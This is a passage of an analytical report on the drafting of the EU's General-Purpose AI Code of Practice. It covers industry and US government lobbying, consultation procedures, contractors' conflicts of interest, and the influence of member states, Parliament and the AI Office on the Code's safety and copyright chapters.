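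Short deadlines were hardest on small organisations, where one or two people often followed the whole process. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about a "rushed procedure". It went further in its public statement, *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), calling the procedures flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The statement adds little as evidence, because it endorsed an investigation for which the council had been a source.

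Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. By then, the chairs had held at least three workshops for providers and a fourth was scheduled. Van der Geest said the organisers told the groups only minor changes were still possible. If so, the workshop came too late to affect the basic choices in the Code, including which risks companies had to assess.

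#### The groups that left

Reporters Without Borders walked out. It had warned about deepfakes, propaganda and false information produced by language models, which threaten the public's access to reliable news. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that "some" civil society organisations left, but names only Reporters Without Borders.

Most groups stayed, though not all of them happily. One representative, who asked not to be named, thought the AI Office could use their participation to "rubber stamp" the result, but feared the Code would be even weaker if they left. Leaving gave a press freedom group little leverage because, unlike a company, it could not weaken the Code by refusing to sign it. It could only make it harder for the Commission to claim that all of civil society had taken part, and the loss of one organisation among several hundred would not make much difference.

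#### The case for the provider workshops

The Commission rejected the criticism. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quoted its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept because, according to the Commission's own web page, providers were invited to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

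Alexander Peukert, the co-chair responsible for copyright, has offered a better defence. He accepts that providers had a special position and argues that the law supports it, because Article 56(3) gives them a stronger claim to take part than it gives civil society. Only providers have to comply with the duties in question, and only they can sign the Code. They also know best how their models work and what the limits of the technology are. Peukert adds that the chairs were free to hold separate meetings with anyone who asked.

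Much of this is persuasive. Drafters can't write workable rules on testing or cybersecurity without asking the people who would have to follow them, and companies won't discuss their security in front of a thousand people. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, also thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Office had included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and had given the providers direct access.

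But the legal argument justifies little beyond holding the workshops. Article 56(3) did not require the AI Office to withhold the minutes, if it did withhold them, or to leave the civil society workshop until the third draft. Being free to ask for a meeting was also less useful than a standing invitation, because a small organisation had to know that it could ask, find the time, and persuade an unpaid chair who was already short of time. There is no public list of these meetings, so it is unclear how many groups got one.

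Corporate Europe Observatory believes the unequal access changed the rules. Its main example is that the chairs moved large-scale discrimination off the mandatory list of risks after Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words. But the effect of the access is hard to establish, because the companies made that request in papers they sent to member states. They could have sent those papers, and threatened not to sign, even if the chairs had never held a provider workshop.

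### The contractors

Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS supported the drafting as a consortium. The Commission had hired them under a 2022 framework contract, which lets an institution order services from firms it has already selected.

Insiders told the two campaign groups that the contractors dealt with participants, handled external communications, and collected questions and input for meetings. The contractors would also review or summarise written comments for the drafting. Wavestone would not say what it did, citing customer privacy, and the other two did not respond.

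The summaries are the most sensitive of these tasks, because whoever writes a summary decides which objections to mention first and which to merge. The chairs also received the submissions, so a contractor could not hide a comment from them just by leaving it out. But 13 unpaid people had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions on the first draft and write a longer second one, so they must have been tempted to rely on the summaries.

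All three contractors had commercial links with companies that the Code would cover. The campaign groups based their complaint to the European Ombudsman on Wavestone's work on Microsoft's AI assistant and Intellera's place in the Accenture group. Their investigation had also found that Wavestone worked with Google's cloud business and was a partner of Amazon's, and that Accenture described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to its task forces on EU policy and a say in its research priorities.

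The EU's financial rules and the Commission's tender excluded contractors whose conflicting interests could affect their work, and the Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the campaign groups that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that business ties do not automatically create a conflict. He thought the contractors' ties were legal but could still be a political and democratic problem. He thought it mattered whether the contractors had declared them, and whether the Commission had accepted them knowingly or checked for itself. The Commission had not replied to the groups when they published in late April 2025.

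### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups turned to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025, when the Commission still had not answered their follow-up questions. They had some reason to expect the Ombudsman to consider their complaint. Kroet noted that in a 2020 case the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about awarding policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market on which they advise. In 2023, after two complaints, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission had assessed conflict-of-interest risks before awarding a contract for a study. One of those complaints came from an MEP who had written to the Commission and received no reply.

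The timing limited what the new complaint could achieve. The contractors had done most of their work by June, and the chairs published the Code five weeks later. The Ombudsman can find maladministration and make recommendations, but it cannot cancel a contract or reopen a text.

The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* concerns a separate complaint, from an MEP, about possible discrepancies between the Code and the Act. On 8 October 2026 the Ombudsman closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption, and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). That inquiry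 did not deal with Wavestone, Intellera or CEPS.

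## Bargaining with AI companies and the US government

The companies could influence the Code even without friendly contractors, because it depended on their signatures. A developer that disliked the text could refuse to sign, but it would then face closer scrutiny and, if the whole Code failed, might face rules written by the Commission.

The balance between the two sides shifted during the drafting. In an interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), Luca Bertuzzi, who followed the process for the news service MLex, said the Commission had once boasted that the AI Act would set rules for the rest of the world, as its data protection law had. By 2025 EU politicians were more worried that Europe was lagging in technology. The Commission had to show that the Act was not holding Europe back, and the best way to do so was for AI companies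 to sign the Code.

The Commission could still put pressure on companies that refused. Bertuzzi described its message as an offer to join a list of good guys, with a target on the back of anyone left off. He was not sure it would follow through, because it had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully. It had also spent almost a year looking for someone to manage its AI safety unit. Companies considering a refusal therefore had to guess how closely a short-staffed regulator would scrutinize them.

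### Opening positions

Industry set out its terms before the AI Office had appointed any chairs. In August 2024 the technology trade association CCIA published *The AIA Code of Practice*, in which the lawyers Padova and Thess (2024) warned that providers would fall back on their own compliance programmes unless the Code was attractive enough to join. They cited the EU's data protection law as a cautionary example. Six years after it took effect, the authorities had approved only two cross-border codes of conduct and six national ones, which legal observers blamed on the cost and the slow procedure.

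The lawyers asked for a clear list of the systemic risks that providers had to consider, and for consistency with international commitments such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. They also wanted the AI Office to keep providers' input separate from everyone else's. Providers soon got their own workshops, though the reason may have been the Act's wording rather than the paper. The lawyers advised against interpreting copyright law in the Code, but the chairs did so.

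After the second draft came out in December, CCIA Europe (2024) accused the chairs of reviving ideas that legislators had rejected, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for large and small developers. It warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process.

### The threats of early 2025

The pressure became public in early 2025. On 17 January eight digital-sector lobbies told the Commission that the Code would add political or legislative requirements that the Act did not provide for, according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*. On 4 February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels, as Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is infeasible* (2025)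 reported. He said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, which Meta was then developing. Meta would not sign without significant changes.

Google cast doubt on whether it would take part in the Code. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told Politico that it was a "step in the wrong direction".

A week later, political leaders met at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised companies that the Code would not create "any extra burden", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft was still a month away, so the chairs had to finish it after their commissioner had publicly made this promise.

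Companies also wrote privately to the chairs and to national governments. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta wrote of "regulatory overreach". A joint paper from several providers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is also marked confidential but is friendlier. In it, the providers thank the chairs for considering earlier comments and acknowledge some clarifications before raising their complaints. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another industry paper, asks for measures that set outcomes and let companies choose the method.

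### The companies' case

Companies' most common complaint was that the chairs had gone beyond the Act. The complaint was strongest on external evaluation, the testing of a model by people independent of the company that made it. A detailed industry paper from spring 2025, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that Recital 114, in the Act's preamble, allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate. But a drafter could reasonably think that the state-of-the-art evaluations Article 55 requires include outside checks for the most capable models.

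The companies also thought the rule was unworkable because the science of evaluating models was young, few outside experts could assess model-level risks, and there were no agreed standards for judging assessors. The paper proposed that the Code should only encourage external assessment before release, and only if three conditions held: the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors. Large developers with their own safety teams would almost never have met the second condition, so the companies with the most capable models would have continued to assess the risks themselves.

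AI companies disagreed about whether third-party testing should be mandatory. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed with safety groups that it should be, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

Some of the other practical objections were stronger. The third draft required a provider to send the AI Office an "adequacy assessment" of each new model four weeks after notifying the Office. The provider would often still be training the model then, so its forecasts of capabilities and risks would be early guesses. The draft also set out qualifications for a company's internal evaluators, such as a PhD, though no evidence linked these to better evaluations. And it required companies to report "near-misses", while the Act refers only to serious incidents.

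Companies objected to having to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". They argued that whether a chatbot manipulates people depends heavily on the product built around the model, and that the Act already bans manipulative systems. This is partly right, but a model's developer is best placed to measure how persuasive the model is, and companies that build on it may have no means of doing so.

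Another complaint was legal uncertainty, because companies had to judge the drafts before the Commission had published its guidelines or its training-data template. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a piece on CCIA's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, also called for the Code to state explicitly that it had no force outside the EU.

The same piece argued that a Code stricter than the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that stayed out. That spring, the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025) and other trade bodies made the threat more openly in a joint statement, warning that legal uncertainty would "deter participation". The argument about disadvantage is weakened because a strict Code also burdens non-signatories, who have to explain where they depart from it.

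The last complaint was that the draft would harm innovation. Meta's confidential paper called it "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". *Key Considerations* argues more narrowly that rules of little value would use up companies' limited resources for managing risk. Neither that paper nor the CCIA piece quantifies the harm.

### The letter from Washington

In April 2025 the US government sided with the companies. Its Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, arguing against adopting the Code in its current form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, which is not public. The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025) reported that, according to a person who knew its contents, the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and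 asked the EU to pause the whole phased introduction of the AI Act unless it addressed the US concerns.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*, described the US approach as a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, and saw a detailed commentary that accompanied it. The US government wanted the code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, align more closely with the Act and protect trade secrets more strongly.

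Industry had asked for all four in its papers that spring. The overlap could mean that companies and officials coordinated, or only that officials had listened to the country's largest technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that they coordinated and that the companies had "weaponised" the government. It cites a presidential order in February that threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined the companies.

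Kroet reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that an AI Office official had noticed no change in the companies' attitude since the new administration took office and described them as "very proactive". The AI Office had reason to play down the pressure, but the companies did keep negotiating.

The EU refused the US government's main demand, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on schedule. The effect of the smaller requests is harder to judge. The final safety chapter was less prescriptive than the third draft, but the companies had been asking for the same things for many months, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

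### The missed deadline and the calls for a pause

The Code was due on 2 May, about a week after the letter became public. The AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission missed the deadline because it "received a number of requests" to keep the consultations open longer. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a notice from the academic publishers' association STM, reports the AI Office as saying that "all stakeholders" had asked for longer feedback cycles. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to growing criticism from US companies and the Trump administration.

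The tight schedule alone would probably have made the Code late. The third draft came out about three weeks behind schedule, before any reports of a letter from Washington, and left the chairs only a month between the last written comments and the deadline. The criticism may explain why the delay grew to ten weeks. The extra weeks helped the companies, because much of the private negotiation over the final text took place then.

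The delay also became an argument for postponing the law itself. By 10 June a possible pause of the Act was formally under discussion, according to *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), although the Commission still aimed to publish the Code in early July. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a review for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, says it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with the technical standards. Those standards mainly concern high-risk AI systems.

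In an open letter on 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and said that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. In a second letter on 3 July, the heads of 46 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The group behind this letter, the EU AI Champions, included SAP, Airbus and Spotify, according to TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns*. Claims Journal's *EU* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Google, Meta, the chip-equipment maker ASML and several EU governments also wanted a delay, partly because the Code was missing.

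The companies were thus citing the Code's lateness after spending months asking the chairs to change its drafts. On the day the Code came out, Caroli and Uuk called some of the messaging "propaganda". Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, a participant that wanted strong rules. Caroli's criticism is more telling because she had warned the chairs, in an earlier analysis for CSIS, that a Code written against industry would be "a void and purposeless exercise".

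A company could want the law postponed and still think the Code was the best way to comply with it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter of 3 July asking for postponement, a few months after saying that regulation was not Europe's main problem. Within days of the Code's publication, Mistral announced that it would sign, and it was among the first companies to do so.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected the calls for delay, saying there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause, according to *AI regulation update* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Lewis Silkin. That was true of the law's dates, but Kroet (2025) had reported on 2 July that the Commission was considering a grace period for companies that signed the Code.

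### Private talks and the late text

According to the European Commission, the provider workshops ran under Chatham House rules, so participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it. Companies also met individual chairs, and the copyright co-chair's university, Goethe University Frankfurt, has published a *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*.

According to his meeting log, Peukert met OpenAI twice between January and May 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba once each. He also met rights holders, including Getty Images, the German press agency dpa (twice), music publishers and academic publishers. The second OpenAI meeting, on 15 April, came after the deadline for written comments, as did one of the dpa meetings and the meeting with academic publishers. There is no sign in the log that he shut out rights holders. The log covers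 only copyright, and there is nothing comparable for the chairs who wrote the safety rules.

The more serious complaint concerns June, when the public had no new draft to read. On 10 June, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was holding bilateral talks with leading AI companies to secure their support. Two weeks later, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that providers had received a streamlined draft of the rules on systemic risk. The other participants got an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July and the text itself on 10 July, when it became public. Providers therefore had a draft of the safety rules at least two weeks before the other participants could read them.

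A group of MEPs went further, asking the Commission why "most providers reportedly received the full text" when it had not consulted Parliament on the late changes, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The word "reportedly" suggests the MEPs may have been relying on the same press reports. Torchio and Goodgeri report that experts in the working groups said the Commission was open at the start but became much less so around the time of the third draft. They thank people from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, so some of this testimony may come from the side that felt excluded.

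The private draft departed from the companies' wishes in some respects. According to Bertuzzi, it broadened the categories of risk to include fundamental rights and democratic processes, and it kept external evaluators while setting out conditions under which companies could use internal teams. The providers' comments on the draft, and the changes the chairs made in response before publication, are not public.

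### Signatures as the measure of success

Ten days before the Code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) set out the critics' case. Paul Nemitz had been the Commission's director responsible for fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that some people in the EU had made the signatures of big technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". The Code was supposed to be a technical aid to compliance, but once officials judged their own policy by the number of signatures, a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign.

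They cited Meta as evidence that the threats had little to do with the text, because Kaplan had rejected the Code months before it was final. His early rejection does not quite show this, since a threat is most useful while the text can still change, and Meta had left itself room to sign. But when Meta refused for good in July, Kaplan again complained of measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. Five months of concessions had not changed Meta's position, which suggests that it wanted more than the chairs could concede, or that no concession would have persuaded it to sign.

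Nemitz and Oueslati wanted the Commission to call the companies' bluff. It could adopt the Code without their signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, using its power at the time to give a code general validity. They pointed out that Google, which once said it could not handle "right to be forgotten" requests, now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also predicted that US courts would treat a failure to follow the Code as negligence, though no court had ruled on this.

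Their strategy would have been risky. They wrongly assumed that Commission rules were certain to follow if the Code failed, and only a few weeks were left. Without signatures, the Commission would have begun enforcement with no company committed to the Code and several probably ready to go to court. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without signatures, and thought the drafters were trying to give companies "enough to get them to sign". I think this is the most likely explanation.

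### Which concessions can be proven

The drafts made some concessions to providers. Providers had feared that an outside assessment before release would amount to advance approval by the authorities, and that reporting an incident would be an admission of wrongdoing. The second draft stated that neither was the case. It also added a decision tree that limited when providers had to use external assessors before release. In her CSIS analysis, Caroli called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour.

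The same draft was stricter in other places. It required companies to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. For the most severe risks, it required them to put roughly as much effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as into their leading research projects outside safety.

The Commission first suggested the grace period in private meetings with providers and admitted it only after press reports, according to Bertuzzi's interview with Jahangir. The Commission gave up fairly little, since it could not issue fines in that first year anyway, though it could have used the time to build cases.

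The second draft required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from third parties, but the final text does not. Communia (2025), an association that defends the public domain, reports that at the last plenary a chair spoke of dropping this requirement because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. Companies wanted it removed, and by Communia's account so did some of their opponents, presumably for other reasons.

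For other apparent concessions, the only evidence is the timing of the changes or their resemblance to requests. One example is the downgrading of large-scale discrimination, which Google and Microsoft had requested. *Key Considerations* asked the chairs to remove the adequacy assessments of individual models, and Torchio and Goodgeri list these among the omissions from the final Code. The chairs may have agreed with the argument, or they may have cut the assessments while shortening a text that nearly everyone found too long. Whistleblower protections were dropped at the same stage, but neither *Key Considerations* nor the CCIA piece asks for that, so it is even less clear who wanted them removed.

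Caroli and Uuk, who were close to the process, write that the chairs and the AI Office spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible". At least some of the late changes were therefore probably concessions, though the statement doesn't identify which ones.

### Why copyright met more resistance than safety

Companies fought hardest over copyright, according to people on both sides. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it affected the core of how companies collect data. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had also pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

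Google and Microsoft objected in their lobby papers that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making companies show that they had complied. The chairs conceded much of this in the third draft. They reduced the duty to check third-party datasets to "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them, and later removed it. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) found that the chairs had made the whole chapter less ambitious.

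Later events point the same way. In June the companies had seen the safety rules but were still "in the dark" on copyright, in Bertuzzi's words. When the Code came out, CCIA Europe conceded that the safety measures were more streamlined, but said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Google's remaining worries when it agreed to sign included departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

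*Key Considerations* is the main evidence against this picture. It gives copyright a single bullet point and spends most of its five pages on the safety rules, which companies resisted in great detail. But most of their objections concerned how much they had to do and how soon, and the chairs could meet many of them by cutting or loosening a measure. The copyright dispute was about whether companies had lawfully obtained the data their models depended on, which is much harder to settle by redrafting.

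The leading developers had also already accepted much of what the safety chapter asks for. Many had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Caroli and Uuk report that even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practice. A company that had publicly said it was already following similar rules would have struggled to call the Code's rules unworkable.

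Copyright rules created a legal risk for AI companies that safety rules mostly did not. Publishers, authors and record companies were already suing AI developers, and their main difficulty was proving that a company had trained on their work. Bertuzzi pointed out that the training-data template could give them evidence to use in US courts as well as in Europe.

The safety rules therefore probably survived in part because the companies they applied to found them acceptable. This is an inference, and it does not explain every rule. Few companies had promised to routinely let outsiders test their models or to report to a regulator, yet the chairs kept rules on both. There is no sign that companies accepted these rules in exchange for concessions on copyright. Such a trade would have been hard to arrange because different chairs wrote the safety and copyright chapters and had no coordinator.

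## Member states, Parliament and the Commission

Member states, as well as companies, could in principle have stopped the Code. The AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of the member states, had to find the finished text adequate before anyone could rely on it. Parliament could not block the Code because Article 56 gives it no part in the process, but its members influenced the safety rules more clearly than any national government did.

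### Why the member states' role looks small

Peukert, the copyright co-chair, thinks the governments played a minor part, even though three of them had probably helped to put codes into the Act. He says the AI Board mostly advised or watched. He suggests this may be because governments could not keep up with the AI Office's pace. The Board and its steering group on general-purpose models were set up only at the end of 2024, after the drafting had begun. The national authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating before the drafting ended.

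The dates support him. The first draft came out on 14 November, and by 10 December the chairs had presented it to member state representatives twice. In under four weeks, a government would have had to read the draft, get its economy, justice and culture ministries to agree on a position, and put that position to the chairs. The second draft came out on 19 December.

The European Commission (2025) gave a different account in a letter of 18 August to the French Senate, writing that France and all other member states had been "closely" involved, including through the Board's group on general-purpose models, and that the chairs had carefully analysed their comments. The Commission was answering a complaint about how the Code was developed, so it had reason to stress how widely it had consulted. Peukert has an interest too, because a small role for governments makes the chairs look more independent.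 But the two accounts are compatible, since governments could have attended every meeting and still changed very little.

### What governments asked for

France has made the most specific claim to have changed the text. After the rules took effect in August 2025, the French Ministry of Culture announced that it had got France's positions on copyright fully incorporated into the Code. It named two results, a statement that the Code does not replace copyright law and a ban on any training on pirate sites.

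Neither is much of an achievement. A voluntary code could not have replaced copyright law, as the Commission wrote in its letter to the Senate. The second claim overstates the rule. Signatories promise to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, but the chairs had dropped the duty to check datasets that companies get from others, which might contain pirated books. France was also not alone in asking for strong rules on piracy, since rights holders wanted them too.

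The European affairs committee of the French Senate adopted an opinion on the draft on 14 May 2025, six weeks after the deadline for written comments. The senators worried about AI's effect on journalism and the rapid spread of false news. According to the Commission, their main concerns about the Code were the drafting process, its transparency, and the template for summarising training data. The Commission says it passed the opinion to the chairs before they finished, but does not say what they did with it.

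Germany's contacts are better documented. According to the log that Goethe University Frankfurt published, Peukert took part in a discussion with the German economy ministry on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft came out. He "discussed final version" with the German government on 25 June and with the Italian and Finnish governments on 27 June. These three governments therefore had a chance to object to the copyright rules about a week before most participants saw even an overview of them. The log does not record whether they objected, and France does not appear in it, so any French pressure probably went through the Commission or the Board.

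Governments may also have had influence that left no trace. Peukert writes that the final text already reflected the red lines of everyone whose agreement it needed, including the Board. If the chairs knew that a large member state would not accept a rule, they could have dropped or changed it without waiting for a formal objection. This is hard to test because the chairs who wrote the safety rules have published no meeting logs, and no government appears to have claimed credit for any of those rules.

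### Lobbying in the capitals

The companies evidently thought governments were worth persuading. *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry by Google's German subsidiary in the Bundestag lobby register, lists six papers on the Code.

| Date | Recipient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Economy ministry | 11 pages |
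| 15 January 2025 | Economy ministry | 102 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Members of the Bundestag | 1 page |
| 17 February 2025 | Finance ministry | 7 pages |
| 17 February 2025 | Finance ministry | 2 pages |
| 25 February 2025 | Digital and transport ministry | 7 pages |

The first paper went out on the day of the first provider workshop. The longest paper went out on the day written comments on the second draft were due, so it may be a copy of what Google sent the chairs.

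Google adjusted the shorter papers to their readers. In the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, it told the finance ministry that "members of civil society" led the working groups. On the same day, in the German one-pager *AI Act Code of Practice*, it told members of the Bundestag that academic experts led them, which was much closer to the truth. In the one-pager, Google also complained of compulsory outside risk assessments at every step of a model's development. This was an exaggeration, because the second draft already limited when companies needed outside assessors before release.

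Google asked the German finance ministry to press for "reasonable efforts" in place of firm duties on copyright opt-outs and on checking datasets. It also criticised the key performance indicators. The third draft, published three weeks later, softened the duty on datasets to reasonable efforts and dropped the indicators. There is no sign that the German government acted on Google's requests. The changes may have had another source, because the chairs had originally planned to publish that draft in the week Google wrote to the ministry, and Google had by then met the chairs itself.

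Google and Microsoft asked member states in confidential papers to make large-scale discrimination an optional risk. Here too, Corporate Europe Observatory did not show that any government took up the request.

In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), published in April, European digital trade associations also urged both the Commission and the member states to ensure a "balanced, effective and pragmatic" Code. The period for written comments had already ended.

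Campaigners for stricter rules were also active in Berlin. In another entry in the Bundestag lobby register, the Future of Life Institute said it wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. Google registered its own interest in the Code two days later, in June 2024, before the AI Office had invited anyone to take part.

### Parliament's objections

Parliament followed the drafting through its working group on the AI Act, which first met on 24 October 2024. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, chaired the group. Parliament lists reports from the group to its committees in every month from January to May 2025, and according to Peukert, Parliament gave its views in every round. In February, Benifei told the internal market committee of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about whether companies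 that build on the models could get the information, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

In late March he and seven others who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen. In the third draft, published two weeks earlier, the chairs had moved most risks to fundamental rights and democracy to a list that companies did not have to consider. The letter, which Fortune published in full, called this "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven MEPs had signed, but two of them had already left Parliament. The eighth signatory was Carme Artigas, the former Spanish minister who had led the negotiations on the Act for the Council. Her signature mattered because it showed that negotiators from both Parliament and the Council agreed about what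 they had intended.

#### The lawmakers' argument

The signatories thought the chairs had confused the question of which models belong in the systemic-risk category with the question of what their providers must assess. Under the Act, the category depends on a model's capabilities or reach. On the signatories' reading, the provider of such a model must then assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, under which a very large platform, once designated, must assess a range of risks without first asking whether its size caused each one. They also cited case law that reserves the essential choices in a field to the legislature, which would make it improper for a code to narrow the Act.

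The wording of the Act only partly supports the signatories. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and a recital mentions discrimination and threats to democratic processes. But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, a phrase the signatories did not quote when they set out what providers must assess. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, so the chairs had a textual reason to ask whether discrimination qualified. Putting nearly all such risks on an optional list, however, left the reference to fundamental rights with little effect.

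The signatories' evidence about their own intentions has limited legal use, because a court would start from the text. A voluntary code also could not formally amend the Act. The Code could still matter in practice, because a company might follow it, ignore discrimination, and tell the Commission that it had complied.

#### What came of it

The lawmakers asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not protect these rights. The Commission told Fortune that it "reserves its position" until it had a final draft. Schaake, who chaired the group on governance, acknowledged the letter's suggestions for the text and its strong wording on the scope of the law. Benifei and other former negotiators met the drafters in person that week, and Benifei came away thinking there was "space for improvement".

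He was right, at least about the list. By late June the chairs had restored fundamental rights and democratic processes to the risk categories in the draft they gave to providers. Civil society groups had written to Virkkunen about the same problem, so the MEPs were not solely responsible for the change. But this is the best-documented case of a public institution changing the safety rules, and the change went against requests from Google and Microsoft.

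Parliament had less success with the last round of cuts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported on 9 July that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency and the weakening of provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. Parliament's working group had met on 17 June, but the MEPs complained that nobody had consulted Parliament on these changes.

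Andrews reported that Benifei and McNamara both belonged to that group. One week later, on 16 July, they jointly welcomed the Code. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025) quoted them calling it a "compromise that retains core protections" despite heavy lobbying and geopolitical tension. They urged every provider to sign and implement the whole Code, and warned against signing for show, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

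The timing helps explain the change of tone. On 9 July there was still a faint chance of altering the text. By 16 July there was none, and the companies were deciding whether to sign. Further attacks from Parliament would mostly have helped those looking for a reason to refuse. Benifei himself told Andrews that providers had won important concessions and now had "no excuse" not to uphold the Code. Axel Voss, the German conservative who had signed the March letter, was less forgiving and still thought the Code narrowed the Act.

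### How the AI Office shaped the content

The AI Office had more influence than any government or MEP, and much of it came from legal advice. None of the chairs who wrote the safety rules was a lawyer, so they had little means of disputing officials' views on whether the Act supported a measure. The advice is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which measures were dropped or kept because of it.

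The Office argued its case in public only once, in a note in the second draft suggesting that systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines. That would have let officials, rather than independent experts, choose which risks count. The idea seems to have been dropped, and the list of risks stayed in the Code. When the European Commission described the planned guidelines in March, it mentioned who counts as a provider, what happens when another company modifies a model, and the exemption for open-source releases.

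The Office kept control of the template for the summary of training data, although Article 56 lists that summary among the subjects a code should cover. It showed participants its preliminary ideas once and accepted written comments. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code, and described it to the French Senate as a balance between rights holders' interests and trade secrets.

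Companies that don't sign the Code must also use the template, so it may matter more than anything the chairs wrote about copyright to a publisher trying to find out whether an AI company used its books.

#### The disagreements with the chairs

Peukert writes that the AI Office and the Commission did not always embrace the chairs' drafting. He gives no example in the main text, and his confidentiality declaration would probably stop him from describing one. The remark doesn't show which side wanted stricter rules. He wrote only the copyright rules, on which he dealt with the Commission's copyright unit, so there may not have been the same friction over safety.

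The note in the second draft is the only public record of a disagreement. The Commission's public statements during the drafting were too guarded to show whether it liked the text.

### The turn to simplification

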